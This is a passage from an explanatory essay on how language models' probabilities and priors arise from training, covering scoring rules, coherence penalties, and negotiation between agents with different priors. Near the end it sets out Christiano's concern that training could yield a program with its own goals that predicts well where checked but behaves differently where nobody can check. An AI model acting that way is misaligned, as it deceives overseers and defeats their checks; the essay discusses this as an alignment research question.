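Developers train the model to minimize the logarithmic score on its next-token predictions. That score is strictly proper, but it rewards predicting what people write. Suppose that in the training data, "yes" follows both "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" 60% of the time, because people like saying yes. Giving "yes" a probability of 0.6 after each question has an expected penalty of 0.673 per answer, compared with 0.693 for a probability of 0.5. A perfectly trained model therefore gives "yes"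 a probability of 0.6 after both questions, the same two numbers as the agent that bought both rain tickets.

A model's stated probabilities are even less directly tied to the weather, because "60%" is also text, and the score rewards predicting the number a writer would give rather than the correct one. Later training with other rewards may change these numbers, and Yamin and colleagues warn that it could teach a model to report distorted probabilities.

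Developers could instead score a model's forecasts against real events. That would reward accuracy, but not necessarily coherence. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.5, and one model assigns credences of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. Each credence has an expected Brier penalty of 0.26, so both models have a total expected penalty of 0.52. Training that scores each question separately would therefore not favor the coherent model over the incoherent one, although credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a lower expected penalty than either.

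Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding models for sets of related answers. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the size of the best Dutch Book as a training penalty, which requires no knowledge of how events turn out. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals. Potash describes its training objective, which penalizes inconsistent probabilities for different explanations of the data. These methods could reduce incoherence, but a Dutch Book penalty would be zero for any coherent prior, even that of a forecaster certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

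### Training data as a prior

A model's expectations at the start of a conversation depend heavily on its training data. Filbry and colleagues cite work showing that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can approximate Bayesian inference in context if researchers train them for it. Suppose a developer trains a transformer on the output of many digit-printing devices whose chances of printing a 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Laplace's rule then gives the lowest expected logarithmic penalty, so a well-trained network will predict like the frequency learner. If nine in ten of the training devices instead print ten 1s and then only 0s, and the rest are like those in the first set, the switch-expecting agent's predictions are best. In both cases, the mixture of devices in the training data becomes the network's prior for a new device.

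Training data don't fully determine a network's predictions. Suppose every training record stops after ten prints. Two networks that make identical predictions about the first ten will have the same training score, even if they make opposite predictions about the eleventh. Which one training produces depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the procedure that adjusts them, which together serve as the network's initial prior. The network's answers to any other question that training never scores, such as whether an answer that nobody can check is true, also depend on this prior.

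One could try using Yudkowsky's construction to elicit a model's prior about the device. (Yamin and colleagues mention other work by Zhu and Griffiths on eliciting priors from language models.) But if a remark about coffee can change a model's forecasts, the result is a prior for one prompt, and another prompt may produce a different one.

### Why developers might care which prior they get

Paul Christiano, who argued that the Solomonoff prior may be malign, has a related worry about neural networks. Fitting a network to data implicitly uses a prior, and he thinks it is the wrong one because networks need a lot of data and generalize in ways that people wouldn't endorse. He gives two reasons to think this is a problem for alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people want, even though it might seem to handicap safe and unsafe systems equally.

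He thinks a wrong prior does more harm on some questions than others. A system that serves people has to answer questions that are hard to specify or check, such as whether they would approve of a plan's side effects. A system with a simple goal might never need to answer them, so the bad prior would give it an advantage over the system that serves people.

Christiano's other reason is that training may find a program that works out a better prior for itself. Such a program could predict well on everything developers check because good predictions serve some goal of its own, but behave very differently where nobody can check. He would prefer to start with a prior so good that no program inside the system could predictably improve on it. He considers it unclear how serious either danger is in practice. Checking for coherence wouldn't remove them, since a program with unwanted goals can have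 perfectly coherent credences.

Jesse Clifton has argued that differences between priors can be dangerous even if each prior is reasonable, because agents with different priors may fail to reach agreements. Suppose the frequency learner and the switch-expecting agent are negotiating over $100 for different owners, just after the device has printed its tenth 1. If they don't settle, each owner pays $15 in costs, and the $100 goes to the frequency learner's owner if the device next prints a 1 or to the other owner if it prints a 0.

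The frequency learner gives a 1 a credence of 0.917, so it expects about $76.70 from refusing to settle. The switch-expecting agent gives a 0 a credence of 0.991 and expects about $84.10. Together they would need more than $160 to prefer a settlement, and there is only $100 to divide. They have seen the same evidence, so showing each other their records won't help. If they had the same credence $c$ in a 1, their expected payoffs from not settling would add up to

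$$(100c - 15) + (100(1 - c) - 15) = 70$$

dollars, leaving room for a settlement that both prefer. Any shared prior would do this, including the switch-expecting agent's, but the owners would have to agree on it before either knew which prior favoured its side.
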